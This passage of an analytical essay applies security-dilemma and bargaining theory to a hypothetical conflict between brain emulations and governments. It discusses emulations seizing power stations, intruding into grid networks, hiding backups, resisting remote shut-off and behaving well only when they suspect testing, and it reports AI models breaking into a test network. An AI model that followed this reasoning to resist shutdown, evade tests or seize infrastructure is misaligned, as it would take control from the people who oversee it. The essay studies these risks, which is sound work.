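Baliga and Sjöström prove that, under certain conditions, this is the only possible outcome, however rare the committed aggressors are. But the conditions are demanding. Leaderships must be very uncertain how much their opponents value each outcome, and at each level of risk there must be another leadership nervous enough to attack. If every leadership except the committed aggressors could tolerate a one-in-three risk, as in the first stag hunt example, then 2 per cent of aggressors would alarm nobody and peace would survive. Baliga and Sjöström note that this is why peace did not break down in an earlier model, which had only greedy and security-seeking states. A small chance of facing an aggressor is therefore dangerous mainly where some of the other leaderships are very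 easily frightened, for example because their people have no backups.

Emulations might create more risk by being numerous. If a hundred clans could each launch an attack, and each independently had a 2 per cent chance of being determined to do so, the chance that at least one was would be about 87 per cent. In the examples above, even a side with good backups could not tolerate a risk that high. A single clan might not be able to do much damage, and the other ninety-nine might help to stop it. But a government that could not tell the clans apart might reasonably fear all of them.

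Talking can help even if nobody can enforce a promise. Baliga and Sjöström show that leaders may send different messages, and so reveal some information, even though all of them want the other side to disarm. In their example, a very tough leader will arm regardless and sends a friendly message to keep the opponent weak. An ordinary leader, who would arm only if nearly certain that the opponent would, also sends a friendly message. A leader in between mainly wants to match whatever the opponent does. This leader sends a hostile message, which makes the opponent more likely to arm but removes the doubt about what will happen. If very tough leaders are rare enough, these messages can reduce the probability of an arms race from certainty to almost zero.

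Friendly messages may come from the most dangerous leader. In 1935 Hitler signed an agreement limiting the German fleet to 35 per cent of Britain's, which he did not intend to keep. Baliga and Sjöström also warn against applying their results on talk to the outbreak of war if the advantage of striking first is large. A side that would attack even a peaceful opponent is in a prisoner's dilemma, and its messages give the opponent no useful information.

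Messages would not prevent wars that start with a false alarm, either. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of uncertainty, using Athens and Sparta as an example. Sparta might have been unsure whether the Athenians wanted to dominate the Peloponnese (mistrust). It might have mistaken a junior Athenian commander's aggression for Athenian policy (misperception). Or it might have seen a naval build-up as a threat while Athens thought the build-up merely confirmed the existing order and assumed Sparta agreed (misunderstanding).

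Emulations and biological humans could run into all of these. Emulations might mistake a failed cooling pump for the beginning of a shutdown and move their backups somewhere safer. The grid operator might then mistake the resulting burst of network traffic for an attack. If the operator spent two hours consulting lawyers before replying, emulations running at five times human speed would experience a ten-hour wait, and might conclude from the silence that an attack was coming.

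### First strikes in the laboratory

These models describe what rational players might do. Several laboratory experiments have tested how people behave when a stranger could hurt them and neither would gain from a fight.

*Preemptive strike* (Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi, 2013) introduced the simplest of these experiments. Two people at separate computers each start with 1,500 yen and have sixty seconds in which either may press a button. Pressing it costs 100 yen, takes 1,000 yen from the other player and disables the other player's button. If neither presses, both keep all their money. Almost half the players pressed, nearly all of them within the first second.

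Some people might enjoy hurting a stranger, so the researchers also ran a version in which only one player had a working button. One person out of 26 pressed it, which is good evidence that most of the attackers in the ordinary game were afraid rather than spiteful. *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making* (Jeon and Mago, 2026) also reports that most people who had chosen to strike switched to defence when the game gave them a way to protect themselves.

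Pressing was also the better bet for a player who cared only about money. If two players press at the same moment, each has an even chance of being first and can expect 950 yen on average. Given the other payoffs, such a player should refrain only if the other is at least 82 per cent likely to refrain, and only about half of the players did. The attackers' fear was justified, but only because so many other people were afraid too.

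*Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017) reports a later experiment with lower stakes. In it, 176 students at Hokkaido University played with 1,000 yen each, and an attack took only 500 yen from its victim. By the same calculation, the level of trust at which refraining becomes the better choice falls to two-thirds, as in the first stag hunt example. This time 19.3 per cent of players pressed the button, so those who didn't press it did better on average. The smaller losses may well have made players calmer, though the two experiments also differed in other ways, such as the time limit. 30 per cent of men pressed the button, compared with about 5 per cent of women.

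The Hokkaido researchers also tested whether people are quicker to attack outsiders. They split the students into two groups by preference for paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. Players attacked members of their own group and of the other group at the same rate, 19.3 per cent. In the 2013 study the rates were 29 per cent for insiders and 32 per cent for outsiders, not a significant difference. Simunovic, in *The Preemptive Strike Game*, had expected players to be gentler with their own group. The Hokkaido sample was large enough to detect a gap of about twenty percentage points but could easily have missed a small one. However, *Does the Presence of Immigrants Increase Perceived Threat?* describes a related game with 1,153 Japanese participants, in which facing an immigrant instead of a Japanese opponent had no significant effect.

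This kind of fear evidently does not require prejudice. But taste in paintings is a weak basis for hostility, and long-standing loyalties can make people crueller. In an online experiment that Jeon and Mago describe, more than 400 Americans could reduce another participant's income at no cost to themselves and with no risk of retaliation. About 11.5 per cent did so when they knew nothing about the other person. Both Democrats and Republicans were more destructive when they knew the person's political affiliation. The division between emulations and biological humans would probably resemble party politics more than a preference for Klee or Kandinsky, especially if one population had owned the other.

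Real opponents usually meet more than once, so Abbink and de Haan (2014), in *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, paired people for many rounds, in which they built up earnings. In any round, a player could pay to "deactivate" the partner, who then lost everything earned so far, earned much less from then on and could not hit back. Nobody used this power when only one player had it, but when both did, the rate of destruction was 77.8 per cent, according to Jeon and Mago. Most strikes came in the first round. Pairs who got through it peacefully came to trust each other, and attacks became much rarer.

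The result is alarming because the players had no quarrel and both would have earned more by keeping the peace. It also suggests that the most dangerous period would be the first one in which each side could cripple the other. Emulations and biological humans might do better than strangers in a laboratory, since they could talk, watch each other's behaviour and build some trust before either could strike.

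Abbink and colleagues later added weapons to the game. Over twelve rounds, players earned between 1.70 and 3.40 Australian dollars a round from lotteries and could spend a dollar on a "rocket" or 1.50 dollars on a strike. A player who struck with more rockets than the other destroyed him and survived, a player who struck with fewer destroyed only himself, and if they had the same number, both lost almost everything. Giving one player a head start of half a rocket sharply increased the number of strikes. When players could not see how many rockets the other had, they did not buy significantly fewer rockets, but they struck much less often, apparently because an attacker could never be sure of winning. Trade between the players also made strikes less likely, though it did not reliably stop them from arming.

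Even a small military lead can be dangerous when the two sides are otherwise evenly matched, if it lets one side win outright. Emulations might gain or lose such a lead whenever a new data centre opened. Secrecy could restrain both sides for a time, but biological humans who could not see what emulations had would probably overestimate the threat.

Some people will also do harm without any fear of attack. Jeon and Mago report destruction rates of 11 to 15.5 per cent in other games where only one person could destroy, well above the one player in 26. People do more harm when they can hide it. In one experiment where destruction cost nothing, players destroyed another's money 8.5 per cent of the time if the victim would know who had done it, and almost 40 per cent of the time if the loss might have been an accident. Power cuts and computer faults often happen by accident, so saboteurs on either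 side could expect to escape blame.

### Why preemptive wars are rare

Preemptive wars are rare, though they would be common if people behaved in politics as they do in these games. In a 1995 study of wars between states since 1816, the political scientist Dan Reiter found three. The Carnegie Council lists them as the First World War, China's intervention in Korea and the Six-Day War of 1967. The First World War is a mixed case because it also involved longer-term fears about rivals' growing strength.

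Lindley (2006), in *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, reached a much larger figure by counting differently. He classed about 29 per cent of the 79 major wars between states from 1816 to 1997 as preemptive or preventive, counting those in which a state content with the existing order attacked one that wanted to change it. His data do not show how soon the attacker expected to be attacked, so he cannot separate preemptive wars from preventive ones, and his count does not contradict the smaller one. On average, the states that started these wars had less than half the power of the states they attacked, which Lindley takes as a sign of desperation.

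Several differences may explain the gap between the laboratory and history. Players in the games could not talk to each other, as diplomats can. Governments that fire the first shot also risk losing allies, which the anonymous students did not have. The most important difference may be that states are hard to destroy. Jervis quotes Adam Smith's reply to a friend who feared that war would ruin England: "there is a great deal of ruin in a nation." A state that loses its airfields on the first morning can usually go on fighting, while a player whose button has stopped working can do nothing.

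Emulations without backups would be more like the player than the state. A population that lived in a few data centres, with no spare hardware and no copies elsewhere, could lose everything in a single attack. If it had backups in several countries and allies among biological humans, it would be more like a state, and the historical record would be more reassuring. However, that record mostly covers wars that happened, so it does not show how often frightened governments nearly attacked, or how many crises ended peacefully because somebody was slow to act.

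Biological humans as a whole are as hard to destroy as any state, but the people who decide whether to attack might not feel safe. A government that believed emulations could disable its communications and power in one night would share some of the fears of the player with the button.

### Would emulations behave like the people in the experiments?

These results are more likely to hold for emulations than for other kinds of AI. An accurate emulation of somebody who pressed the button in Hokkaido would have that person's fears and memories, and would probably press it again. There is no comparable reason to expect an AI built in some other way to fear a stranger, or not to. It might play the game perfectly or pursue a goal the experimenters had never thought of.

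The comparison is still imperfect because the participants risked a few thousand yen at most, and many were students. Emulations would risk their lives, which could make them more cautious or more desperate. An imperfect copy might also feel more or less fear than the original person.

Copying would change the results in a different way. In the Hokkaido experiment, 34 of 176 people (19 per cent) pressed the button, each deciding separately. A clan of 176 recent copies of one person would tend to decide alike, so either nearly all of them would press it or nearly none would. The average over many clans might still be 19 per cent, but the outcome of any particular crisis would depend heavily on who had been copied.

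Copies could also make an emulation's intentions easier to discover. A government could, in principle, put one copy through a hundred simulated crises and see how often it attacked, which it could not do with a foreign president. This might remove much of the uncertainty on which Baliga and Sjöström's model depends. But emulations would know about such tests and might behave well whenever they suspected one. They would also have good reason to be angry about being tested, and any copies a government held for this purpose would also be hostages.

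Suppose that emulations can always press the button before a biological human can, in the original game with 1,500 yen each. The human then has no reason to attack out of fear, because the emulation will press first if it presses at all, and if it doesn't, the human does better by not pressing either. The emulation therefore has less reason to expect an attack. But it can also be sure of keeping 1,400 yen by striking, so it should strike if it thinks the chance of being attacked is above 10 per cent. If the two were equally fast, the threshold would be about 18 per cent.

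Faster emulations might therefore be calmer opponents if they trusted the humans they faced, and more dangerous if they did not. The reasoning also depends on both players starting at the same moment. A government could prepare an attack for months and begin it without warning, and the emulations' quick reactions might then come too late.

Finally, groups would make most of the important decisions. *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict* (Mifune, Hizen and colleagues, 2016) cites earlier findings that belonging to a group makes people greedier and facing a group makes them more afraid. Jeon and Mago review experiments with more than 10,000 people, in which the share who chose to destroy a stranger's money rose from about 4 per cent when they decided alone to 13 per cent when they decided as part of a group. The main reason seems to be that nobody felt personally responsible.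 Destruction fell markedly when others could see who had chosen it or when members had to justify their choice in discussion. *Preemptive Strikes or not* (Song, 2023) found that players in a group version of the button game felt intense fear and also hope, but did not attack more or less often.

A cabinet that has to defend its decision in public may therefore be safer than an anonymous committee. A clan of near-identical copies is harder to judge. Its members could deliberate for as long as they liked, but they might all find the same bad argument convincing. A copy who helped start a war could also tell itself that any of the others would have done the same.

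## Telling defence from attack when the contest is over computers

A side that fears attack must judge its opponent mostly by what it can see, such as guards at a substation, a new power plant or a burst of network traffic. Jervis argues that two things determine how alarming such signs should be. One is the offence-defence balance, meaning how easy it is to take or destroy another side's assets compared with protecting them. The other is whether observers can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones.

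### Jervis's four situations

Jervis breaks the offence-defence balance down into two questions. The first is whether a dollar spent on attack achieves more than a dollar spent on defence. If it does, each side has to outspend the other and an arms race is likely. The second is whether the side that moves first has an advantage, given the forces both sides already have. If it does, a crisis can turn into a war within days. The two answers usually match, but with emulations they might not. Backups and spare generators could make a data centre cheap to protect over several years, but anyone who attacked before the work was finished would still win easily.

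If defence has the advantage, new arms add more to their owner's safety than they take from anyone else's. If defensive preparations also look different from offensive ones, peaceful states can recognise one another, and an aggressor gives warning by acquiring things only an attacker needs. Jervis combines the two variables as follows.

| | Attacking is easier | Defending is easier |
|---|---|---|
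| **Defensive and offensive preparations look alike** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states arm like aggressors and have reason to strike first | A milder dilemma: peaceful states can probably all be safe at once |
| **They look different** | No true dilemma, but aggression pays, and a peaceful state may still attack out of fear | Doubly stable: peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive arms |

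Jervis thinks that most of history resembles the milder dilemma, and that Europe before the First World War came close to the doubly dangerous situation. But he says Europe would have been doubly stable if its leaders had understood their own weapons. Trenches and machine guns gave the defender an overwhelming advantage, but the leaders expected whoever attacked first to win quickly. Generals who had known better would have hurried to their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory. A false belief about whether attack or defence has the advantage can evidently be as dangerous as a real advantage for the attacker.

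Some features of a conflict over hardware would favour attack. Power lines run for hundreds of miles, and nobody can guard all of them. Emulations would also be unable to fight back if their computers stopped. Jervis observes that states must use highly vulnerable weapons before an enemy can destroy them, but that the danger depends on when the weapons are vulnerable. A missile that an enemy can shoot down only after launch gives its owner no reason to hurry. Emulations would have a reason to attack early, because they would be vulnerable while they waited.

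Other features would favour defence, at least against an attacker who wants to keep what it captures. A government that wants emulations' labour has to capture the computers in working order, with the minds on them intact. Emulations that want electricity have to capture a power station and keep it running. Destroying either is much easier, so a greedy attacker has a harder task than a frightened one, who only needs the threat to be gone. If both sides were mainly afraid, it would be better for the frightened attacker to have the harder task.

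Outsiders would also find it hard to tell what emulations' hardware was for, because the same chips can run a lawyer, a nurse or a saboteur. There is also no obvious limit to how much hardware peaceful emulations might want, since they could always fill more computers with more people. In January 1939, Mussolini told the British prime minister Neville Chamberlain that Hitler was arming for defence. Chamberlain replied that Germany was already too strong for anyone to attack successfully, and asked why it wanted more arms. He was assuming that defence requires only a limited amount of arms. The same test would not work well for emulations, because an innocent wish for a larger population would look much like preparation for war. A world with a few data centres and no distant backups would therefore probably be close to Jervis's doubly dangerous situation.

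### Measures that protect one side and alarm the other

Some measures would be easier to interpret than others. Jervis argues that defence essentially means keeping the other side out of one's own territory, and that a purely defensive weapon can do this without being able to enter the enemy's territory. Forts are the clearest example. The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga thought the distinction hopeless because a weapon is offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". Sir John Simon, then British Foreign Secretary, replied to such critics that many cases fall clearly on one side or the other even if the line between them is blurred.

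With computers, the equivalent test is whether a measure only keeps others away from one's own machines and power supply, or could also disable theirs. The table applies this test to six measures.

| Measure | What it protects | How it may look to the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Emulations guard the power switches at their data centre | Their electricity, against a sudden cut | Biological humans lose a way of stopping them, but the guards threaten nobody who stays away |
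| A government installs a remote shut-off | Biological humans, if emulations attack | A weapon that could stop everyone in the data centre without warning |
| Emulations buy their own power plants | Their electricity, against a long blockade | An escape from human control, and a hold over the public if the plants also supply the grid |
| Emulations scatter backups over several countries | Their lives, against a raid or a fire | Preparation for a war that they expect to survive |
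| Emulations use hardware that destroys itself if anyone breaks in | Their minds, against theft and enslavement | Little threat, unless hospitals or banks also depend on the hardware |
| Either side monitors networks for signs of attack | Whoever is watching, by giving early warning | Harmless on the watcher's own network, but like the start of an attack on the other side's |

The remote shut-off fails the test most clearly, even if the government that installs it only wants insurance. A secret shut-off would be worse. Jervis notes that weapons that depend on surprise are nearly always offensive, and he quotes a nineteenth-century Philadelphia newspaper's view that hidden knives are useless for defence. A shut-off would also create a new weakness, since anyone who hacked into it could use it.

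Guarded switches are the closest equivalent to a fort, but even forts can help an aggressor. In 1936 the German foreign minister predicted that once German fortifications kept France out, the countries of Central Europe would see that France could no longer come to their aid and would change their policies. A government might likewise worry less about the guards than about what emulations would do once nobody could stop them.

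Backups raise the same problem more sharply, even though they cannot hurt anyone while in storage. Jervis describes how nuclear weapons reversed the usual meaning of defence. If each country keeps the peace by being able to destroy the other's cities, then a system that protects cities looks offensive, because its owner could attack without fearing the reply. This was one reason the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences. A government that relied on its ability to switch emulations off might see distant backups in the same way. Backups attached to thousands of idle chips would be more threatening than backups on tapes in a vault, because they could be run at short notice.

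A power plant would be easier to interpret if its output matched the needs of the data centre it served. Jervis points out that states are especially alarmed when a rival builds or seizes transport links with no commercial value, since only a military purpose would explain them. A plant that produced far more power than its data centre used, and had no other customers, would cause similar alarm.

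Hanson proposed self-destructing "skulls" as protection against pirates. They would also give a government less to gain from a raid, since it could not put the captured minds to work. But they would not deter a government that wanted the emulations dead, because breaking in would kill them. Hanson imagined that the skulls could also self-destruct on command. An enemy who learned the command could then kill a whole population from a distance. Emulations would be wise to use such hardware only if they had recent backups elsewhere.

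### Seizing infrastructure out of fear

Most of the measures in the table leave the other side's property alone. But emulations that depend on somebody else's power station may feel unsafe until they control it. Jervis observes that countries that cannot supply themselves often try to control their sources of supply, so that goods keep arriving in wartime. He says this partly explains Japan's expansion into China and Southeast Asia before the Second World War. If an international authority could guarantee access to supplies, this motive would disappear. Without one, even a state that would rather keep its existing borders may expand.

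Japan's position in 1941 shows how quickly such a motive can lead to war. In July, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, the United States froze Japan's assets, which in practice ended American oil sales to Japan, and the British and the Dutch took similar steps. Japan had bought about four-fifths of its oil from the United States, and its reserves would have lasted less than two years in a war. The Dutch East Indies had oil, but the American-held Philippines lay close to the sea route home. Jervis notes that a secure American base there could have cut off Japanese shipping. Japan's leaders therefore planned to attack the United States as well as the oilfields, and they went to war in December.

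Emulations threatened with a power cut would have far less time. A data centre typically keeps enough diesel for one to three days. Even at five times human speed, two days would give the emulations only ten days of their own time to negotiate, find another supplier or seize the substation. If they seized it, they would still depend on the power station that supplied it and the gas pipeline that supplied the power station. The British statesman Arthur Balfour similarly complained that, every five years or so, the generals discovered another distant region that Britain had to guard in order to defend India. Each further seizure would bring the emulations closer to controlling the electricity that biological humans needed to live, and would give those humans a defensive reason to take it back.

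The embargo was a response to Japanese aggression. Japan had been trying to conquer China since 1937, and its leaders could probably have got the oil back by withdrawing. Trade with the United States, its most important partner, had not restrained them. But the embargo also gave Japan a deadline for going to war, because its fleet would grow weaker every month it waited. A government that tried to restrain emulations by threatening to cut their power might set them a similar deadline, whether or not they were peaceful.

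Jervis treats the search for supplies as separate from the security dilemma, but the political scientist Charles Glaser treats it as an integral part of the dilemma in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997). Glaser's view fits emulations better, because a power station that protects one side from a blockade may also let that side blockade the other.

### Whether computing time is easy to steal

Emulations might also seize hardware remotely. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) strongly link the risk from emulation to the contest between attackers and defenders in computer security. They think emulation is comparatively safe if owners can essentially enforce their property rights in computing time, but more likely to destabilise relations between human powers if computing time is easy to steal.

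If computers were easy to steal, emulations and humans could plausibly end up racing to seize them, because emulations can turn computing time directly into more people. If emulations had to rent every computer, others could watch their numbers grow. If they could steal computers, one faction could multiply overnight on other people's machines. Nobody else would know how large it was, and every other faction and government would have a reason to take spare computers before that faction did.

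Hanson disagreed in 1994. He regarded emulated soldiers, who need not fear death if they have recent backups, as another case of labour becoming cheaper, which gives little reason to think that either attack or defence costs more. That is reasonable for tanks and trenches, but emulations that capture a data centre, unlike soldiers who capture a trench, can use it to make more soldiers.

At present, theft on this scale would be difficult. If one mind needs tens of thousands of closely linked AI chips, nobody could run it on a million hacked laptops around the world. The thief would need a large part of a data centre, and the owner would soon notice. As chips improved and one mind needed fewer of them, this protection would weaken. Eckersley and Sandberg also think it safer for emulation to arrive sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. They tentatively favour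 openness, suggesting that developers should share their methods if computers can be kept secure, but that sharing may be more dangerous if deep insecurity is unavoidable.

Their optimism about security is harder to share after recent tests of AI systems. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes attacks by two AI models on the hardest simulated company network the institute has built. The network had strong security controls, and its designers had not planted a way in. Both models broke through in every completed run without human help, while an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. Until April 2026, no model had managed such a break-in even on the institute's small, weakly defended network.

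The conditions favoured the attackers because the testers had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, nobody was actively defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in tests on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 39 per cent of the hard challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 17 per cent. Neither solved any in the most difficult category.

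Such results show that attack has become easier, but not that it has become easier than defence. An owner can use the same models to find and repair weaknesses before an attacker arrives. Breaking into a network also doesn't give an attacker physical control of the computers, so the owner may still be able to unplug them. Emulations and governments would both have such tools, so the advantage might go to whichever side acted first.

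### Breaking into a network in self-defence

Hacking makes defence and attack even harder to tell apart. Buchanan explains in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017) that a serious cyberattack takes long preparation, because the attackers usually have to enter the target's network in advance, study it and design their software to fit. A government that wants to be able to attack in a future crisis must therefore break in during peacetime, even if it hopes never to attack.

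Governments also break into networks purely to protect themselves. Buchanan describes how the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic intelligence agency, dealt with a group of Chinese hackers, drawing on documents leaked by Edward Snowden. The agency's defenders asked its intrusion specialists for help. The specialists first broke into the infrastructure the hackers worked through, then into five of the computers the hackers launched their operations from. There they found the names of future targets and the code for new tools. The defenders could use this information to block attacks before they arrived.

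Buchanan compares this with stationing soldiers in a rival's territory to watch for an invasion. The soldiers might give excellent warning, but everyone would regard their arrival as itself an invasion. Governments put up with more from spies, because all governments spy. But an intruder who can read files may also be able to erase them. The hackers who wiped computers at Sony and at the oil company Aramco needed no more access than a defensive intrusion requires. A reviewer in a roundtable from ISSF, a scholarly forum on international security, also notes that software used for espionage can easily be used for attack.

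Emulations that feared a shutdown would have a strong reason to look inside the grid operator's network, where they would find the maintenance schedule and any order to disconnect them. If the operator discovered them there, it could not tell whether they had come to read the schedule or to take over the switches. According to Buchanan, how a government interprets an intrusion is likely to depend on how much it trusts the intruder, how critical the network is and how dangerous it thinks intrusions are in general. An intrusion by emulations into the power grid would probably look alarming on all three counts. Emulations would probably be just as alarmed if a government's agents entered the computers they run on, since an intruder there could alter their minds as well as their files.

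### Can anyone measure the balance?

One objection to Jervis's scheme is that nobody can measure the offence-defence balance well enough to apply it. His own examples support this. Generals misjudged the balance before both world wars. After the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, analysts first concluded that cheap missiles had restored the advantage to defence, but further study left the matter unclear. Jervis concedes that there is no simple way to tell which side has the advantage. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* also cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argued that wars have not been more frequent in the periods when the theory predicts more of them.

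The problem would be worse for emulations because no such war has been fought and much of the balance would be secret. Buchanan quotes an American cybersecurity official as saying that cyber capabilities are very easy to defend against if you know much about them. Governments therefore hide them, so neither side can count the other's. An estimate could also go out of date within months, as the improvement in AISI's tests between April and December 2026 suggests.

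This seems a good reason to distrust general claims that emulation favours attack or defence. But an engineer can still usefully estimate what it would cost to disable a particular substation, how long repairs would take and how much a second power line would help. We can use such estimates to identify where a surprise attack would be most tempting, though not to predict who would win a war.

### Fear or ambition

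Suppose emulations have just put guards on their power switches. A government that follows the spiral model would assume they are afraid and try to reassure them, perhaps by giving up its remote shut-off. A government that follows the deterrence model would assume they are testing its resolve and demand that they remove the guards, fearing that a concession would invite larger demands. Either policy is dangerous if the government has misjudged why the emulations posted the guards.

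Jervis gives an example of each mistake. Britain in the 1930s was so anxious to avoid repeating 1914 that it treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances. In 1949, during hearings on the NATO treaty, Senator Tom Connally and Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed that only a country planning aggression had cause to fear the alliance, just as only burglars need fear a law against burglary. On this reasoning, any Soviet objection was evidence of aggressive intent. A government could easily argue in the same way that only emulations planning a revolt had reason to mind a remote shut-off switch. But a law-abiding emulation would also have reason to mind, because the switch could kill it by mistake or be used against it by a new government after the next election.

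In his 1997 article, Glaser finds a gap in Jervis's account of how such suspicion grows. Jervis says that states often cannot infer motives from weapons and so assume the worst. Glaser replies that if a weapon reveals nothing about motives, a rational government should think no worse of its owner. Its suspicion should depend on whether it believes the other side may already feel safe.

Suppose, for illustration, that a government thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that emulations want to dominate humanity, and that emulations with that aim would certainly guard their switches. If it thinks peaceful emulations would certainly do so too, seeing guards gives it no reason to change its estimate. But if it believes its own good intentions are so obvious that half of all peaceful emulations would not bother with guards, seeing them raises the estimate to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or about 33 per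 cent. The government becomes more suspicious only because it overestimates how safe it makes emulations feel.

The same side may also act from both fear and ambition. Glaser (1992), in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*, separates how greedy a state is from how insecure it is, and argues that the spiral and deterrence models both overlook states that are greedy and insecure at once. Threats may deter such a state from expanding for gain but also make it more afraid, while concessions may calm its fears but encourage it to expand. Glaser also notes that a state may exaggerate the danger it is in because it fails to see that its own greed has turned others against it. This fits Japan in 1941 fairly well, and could also fit emulations that kept taking over data centres and were then surprised when the government prepared to cut their power.

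Against an opponent that may be either ambitious or frightened, it makes sense to protect one's own supplies as well as possible while threatening the other side's as little as possible. A government could put more guards and spare transformers on the public grid, which would hinder an ambitious faction without giving a frightened one more to fear. Such a policy will not always be available, because the only way to stop an attack launched from a data centre may be to cut its power, which is what the emulations fear most.

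Behaviour might still give some clues. Emulations that wanted only safety should be satisfied with a guarantee of reliable electricity that nobody could cut off suddenly, while ambitious ones would probably ask for more. But ambitious emulations could accept the offer and wait until they were stronger, and peaceful ones might refuse it because they did not trust the guarantee. Emulations could test a government in a similar way by asking it to cut their power only in a narrow set of emergencies. A refusal would be worrying, though it might only mean that officials could not agree on what counted as an emergency.

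Even a violent seizure would not show whether emulations were acting out of aggression or insecurity. Glaser argues that evidence that Germany deliberately provoked the First World War would not refute the spiral model, because German leaders might have wanted war out of insecurity. Emulations that stormed a power station might likewise be trying to conquer the country or to avoid an imminent shutdown, and the government might have to respond before it could find out which.

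A government's response could also change the makeup of the emulation population. Glaser argues that a military policy may affect an adversary mainly by strengthening one domestic faction against another, rather than by teaching its leaders anything. This may take years in a human country, but a clan of emulations threatened with a power cut could make a thousand more copies of its most suspicious member by the next morning. A government that had mistaken a frightened population for a hostile one might then face one that really was hostile.

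## Why a bargain over hardware could break down as emulations gain power

A war over hardware would destroy chips, power stations and minds that both sides wanted to keep. If emulations and biological humans foresaw this, they could work out who would probably win, divide the hardware accordingly and avoid the damage. Fear alone does not explain why they would fail to do so. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) makes this criticism of security dilemma theory. One side's weapons may well make the other less safe, but two frightened governments can still negotiate, so a theory of war has to explain what stops them from finding a deal that both would prefer to fighting.

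### The bargaining model

In Fearon's simplest example, two people are dividing $100. They can agree on a split, or each can pay $20 to fight, with an even chance of winning everything. Fighting is worth an average of $30 to each of them, the expected winnings of $50 minus the $20 cost, so both would do better with any split that gives each more than $30. Uneven odds shift the range of acceptable splits but do not eliminate it. If one person were 80 per cent likely to win, fighting would be worth $60 to that person and nothing to the other, so both would prefer any split that gave the stronger one between $60 and $100.

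The argument assumes that neither side likes gambling with its survival and that the two sides can divide what they are disputing. Fearon thinks the second assumption usually holds, because governments can pay each other or settle several disputes together. Lotteries can also help divide things, and Mafia families have used them to allocate construction contracts. Hardware is easier to share than most things, since the same chips can run emulations for part of the day and a hospital's software for the rest.

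Fearon finds two main reasons why rational sides might fight anyway. They may disagree about who would win, or they may face a commitment problem, in which neither can rely on the other to keep a deal that both prefer to war. A large advantage from striking first can cause a commitment problem. Suppose whoever attacks first in the $100 example wins three times out of four. Attacking is then worth $55, so each person needs at least $55 to stay peaceful, but there is only $100 to share.

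Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages have often been large enough to cause a war by themselves, since the countries that fought in 1914 had the same weapons while they were still at peace. He also finds it far-fetched that two governments in a stag hunt would fail to keep the peace, because they could talk to each other, unlike the strangers in the laboratory. If he is right, the greater danger comes from problems that talking does not solve.

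### Disagreement about who would win

If both people in the example are certain of winning, each values a fight at $80, and no split can satisfy both. Fearon argues that two rational sides with the same evidence should reach the same estimate, so this disagreement means at least one of them knows something the other does not. That side could reveal what it knows, but each side has a reason to exaggerate its strength to get better terms, so the other has a reason to doubt its claims. A side that explains exactly how it would win may also help its opponent stop it.

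Goldstein expects such disagreements to be especially common between humans and AI systems. Scores on AI tests do not measure an AI's chance of winning a war, and researchers have little insight into how AI systems make decisions. Humans and AI systems might also draw different conclusions from the same evidence, and they would have no earlier wars between them to learn from. Many people might assume that an AI could never be more than a docile tool, and so that humans were certain to win.

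Emulations would be easier to assess in some ways. A copy of an experienced engineer could do roughly what the engineer could, and would weigh evidence much as other people do. Goldstein also worries about AI systems that decide within nanoseconds, but that worry does not apply to a mind running at five times human speed. The lack of earlier wars would remain a problem, as would overconfidence among people who, like Caplan, expect emulations to be docile.

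The greatest uncertainty would probably be about how many emulations there were and what backups they had. Emulations could prove that they would survive a raid by showing the government where their backups were, but the government could then destroy the backups. A government with a secret way into the emulations' network would have the same difficulty, because the emulations could block it once they knew about it. Each side might therefore be most determined to hide the facts that would best persuade the other to compromise.

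Fearon describes how such uncertainty can lead a rising state to seek a war to show that it is stronger than others realise. It can also lead a small group to fight a war it expects to lose so that others think it hard to subdue, as Finland or the Chechens may have done. Early emulations would be few and easy to exploit, so they would have some reason to seek such a reputation. They would also lose less than people would by fighting for it, if the emulations who died had recent backups.

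There is less historical evidence for disagreements about strength than the theory suggests. Fearon knows of no clear case in which leaders lowered their estimate of their own chance of victory because an opponent refused to back down. But leaders very often revise their view of how willing the opponent is to fight. Emulations' human minds would help in judging that willingness only to a point, since people have often misjudged how much hardship other people would endure.

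### A deal with a side that is growing stronger

Suppose now that both sides know exactly how strong they are, but emulations are becoming stronger. The hardware and everything it produces are worth 1 unit in each of two periods. Biological humans have an 80 per cent chance of winning a war in the first period, but only 30 per cent in the second, when there will be many more emulations. War destroys 20 per cent of the value, and whoever wins a war in the first period keeps what is left for both periods.

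Fighting now would give the humans 0.8 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.28 units on average. To prevent war, the emulations could offer them at most the whole unit in the first period. In the second period, the emulations would be stronger and the humans could expect only 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 from fighting, so the emulations would have no reason to offer more than that. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.24 to the humans, so they attack.

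Both sides lose by fighting. War leaves the emulations with 0.32 on average, whereas the peace that the humans rejected would have given them 0.76. The emulations would gladly promise the humans another 0.04 units, but they would have to hand these over in the second period, when the humans could no longer force them to.

If the humans' later chance of winning were 50 per cent, they could expect 0.4 in the second period. Peace would be worth up to 1.40, so a bargain would exist. If their later chance were below 35 per cent, no bargain would exist. The table shows how other changes affect the result.

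| Case | War now, for humans | Best peace, for humans | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans' chance of winning falls from 80 to 30 per cent | 1.28 | 1.24 | Humans attack |
| It falls only to 50 per cent | 1.28 | 1.40 | A bargain exists |
| It falls to 30 per cent, but war destroys 25 per cent of the value | 1.20 | 1.225 | A bargain exists |
| It falls to 30 per cent, but emulations later share equally what peace saves | 1.28 | 1.34 | A bargain exists |
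| It falls to 30 per cent, and emulations must keep a tenth of the hardware in the first period | 1.28 | 1.14 | Humans attack |

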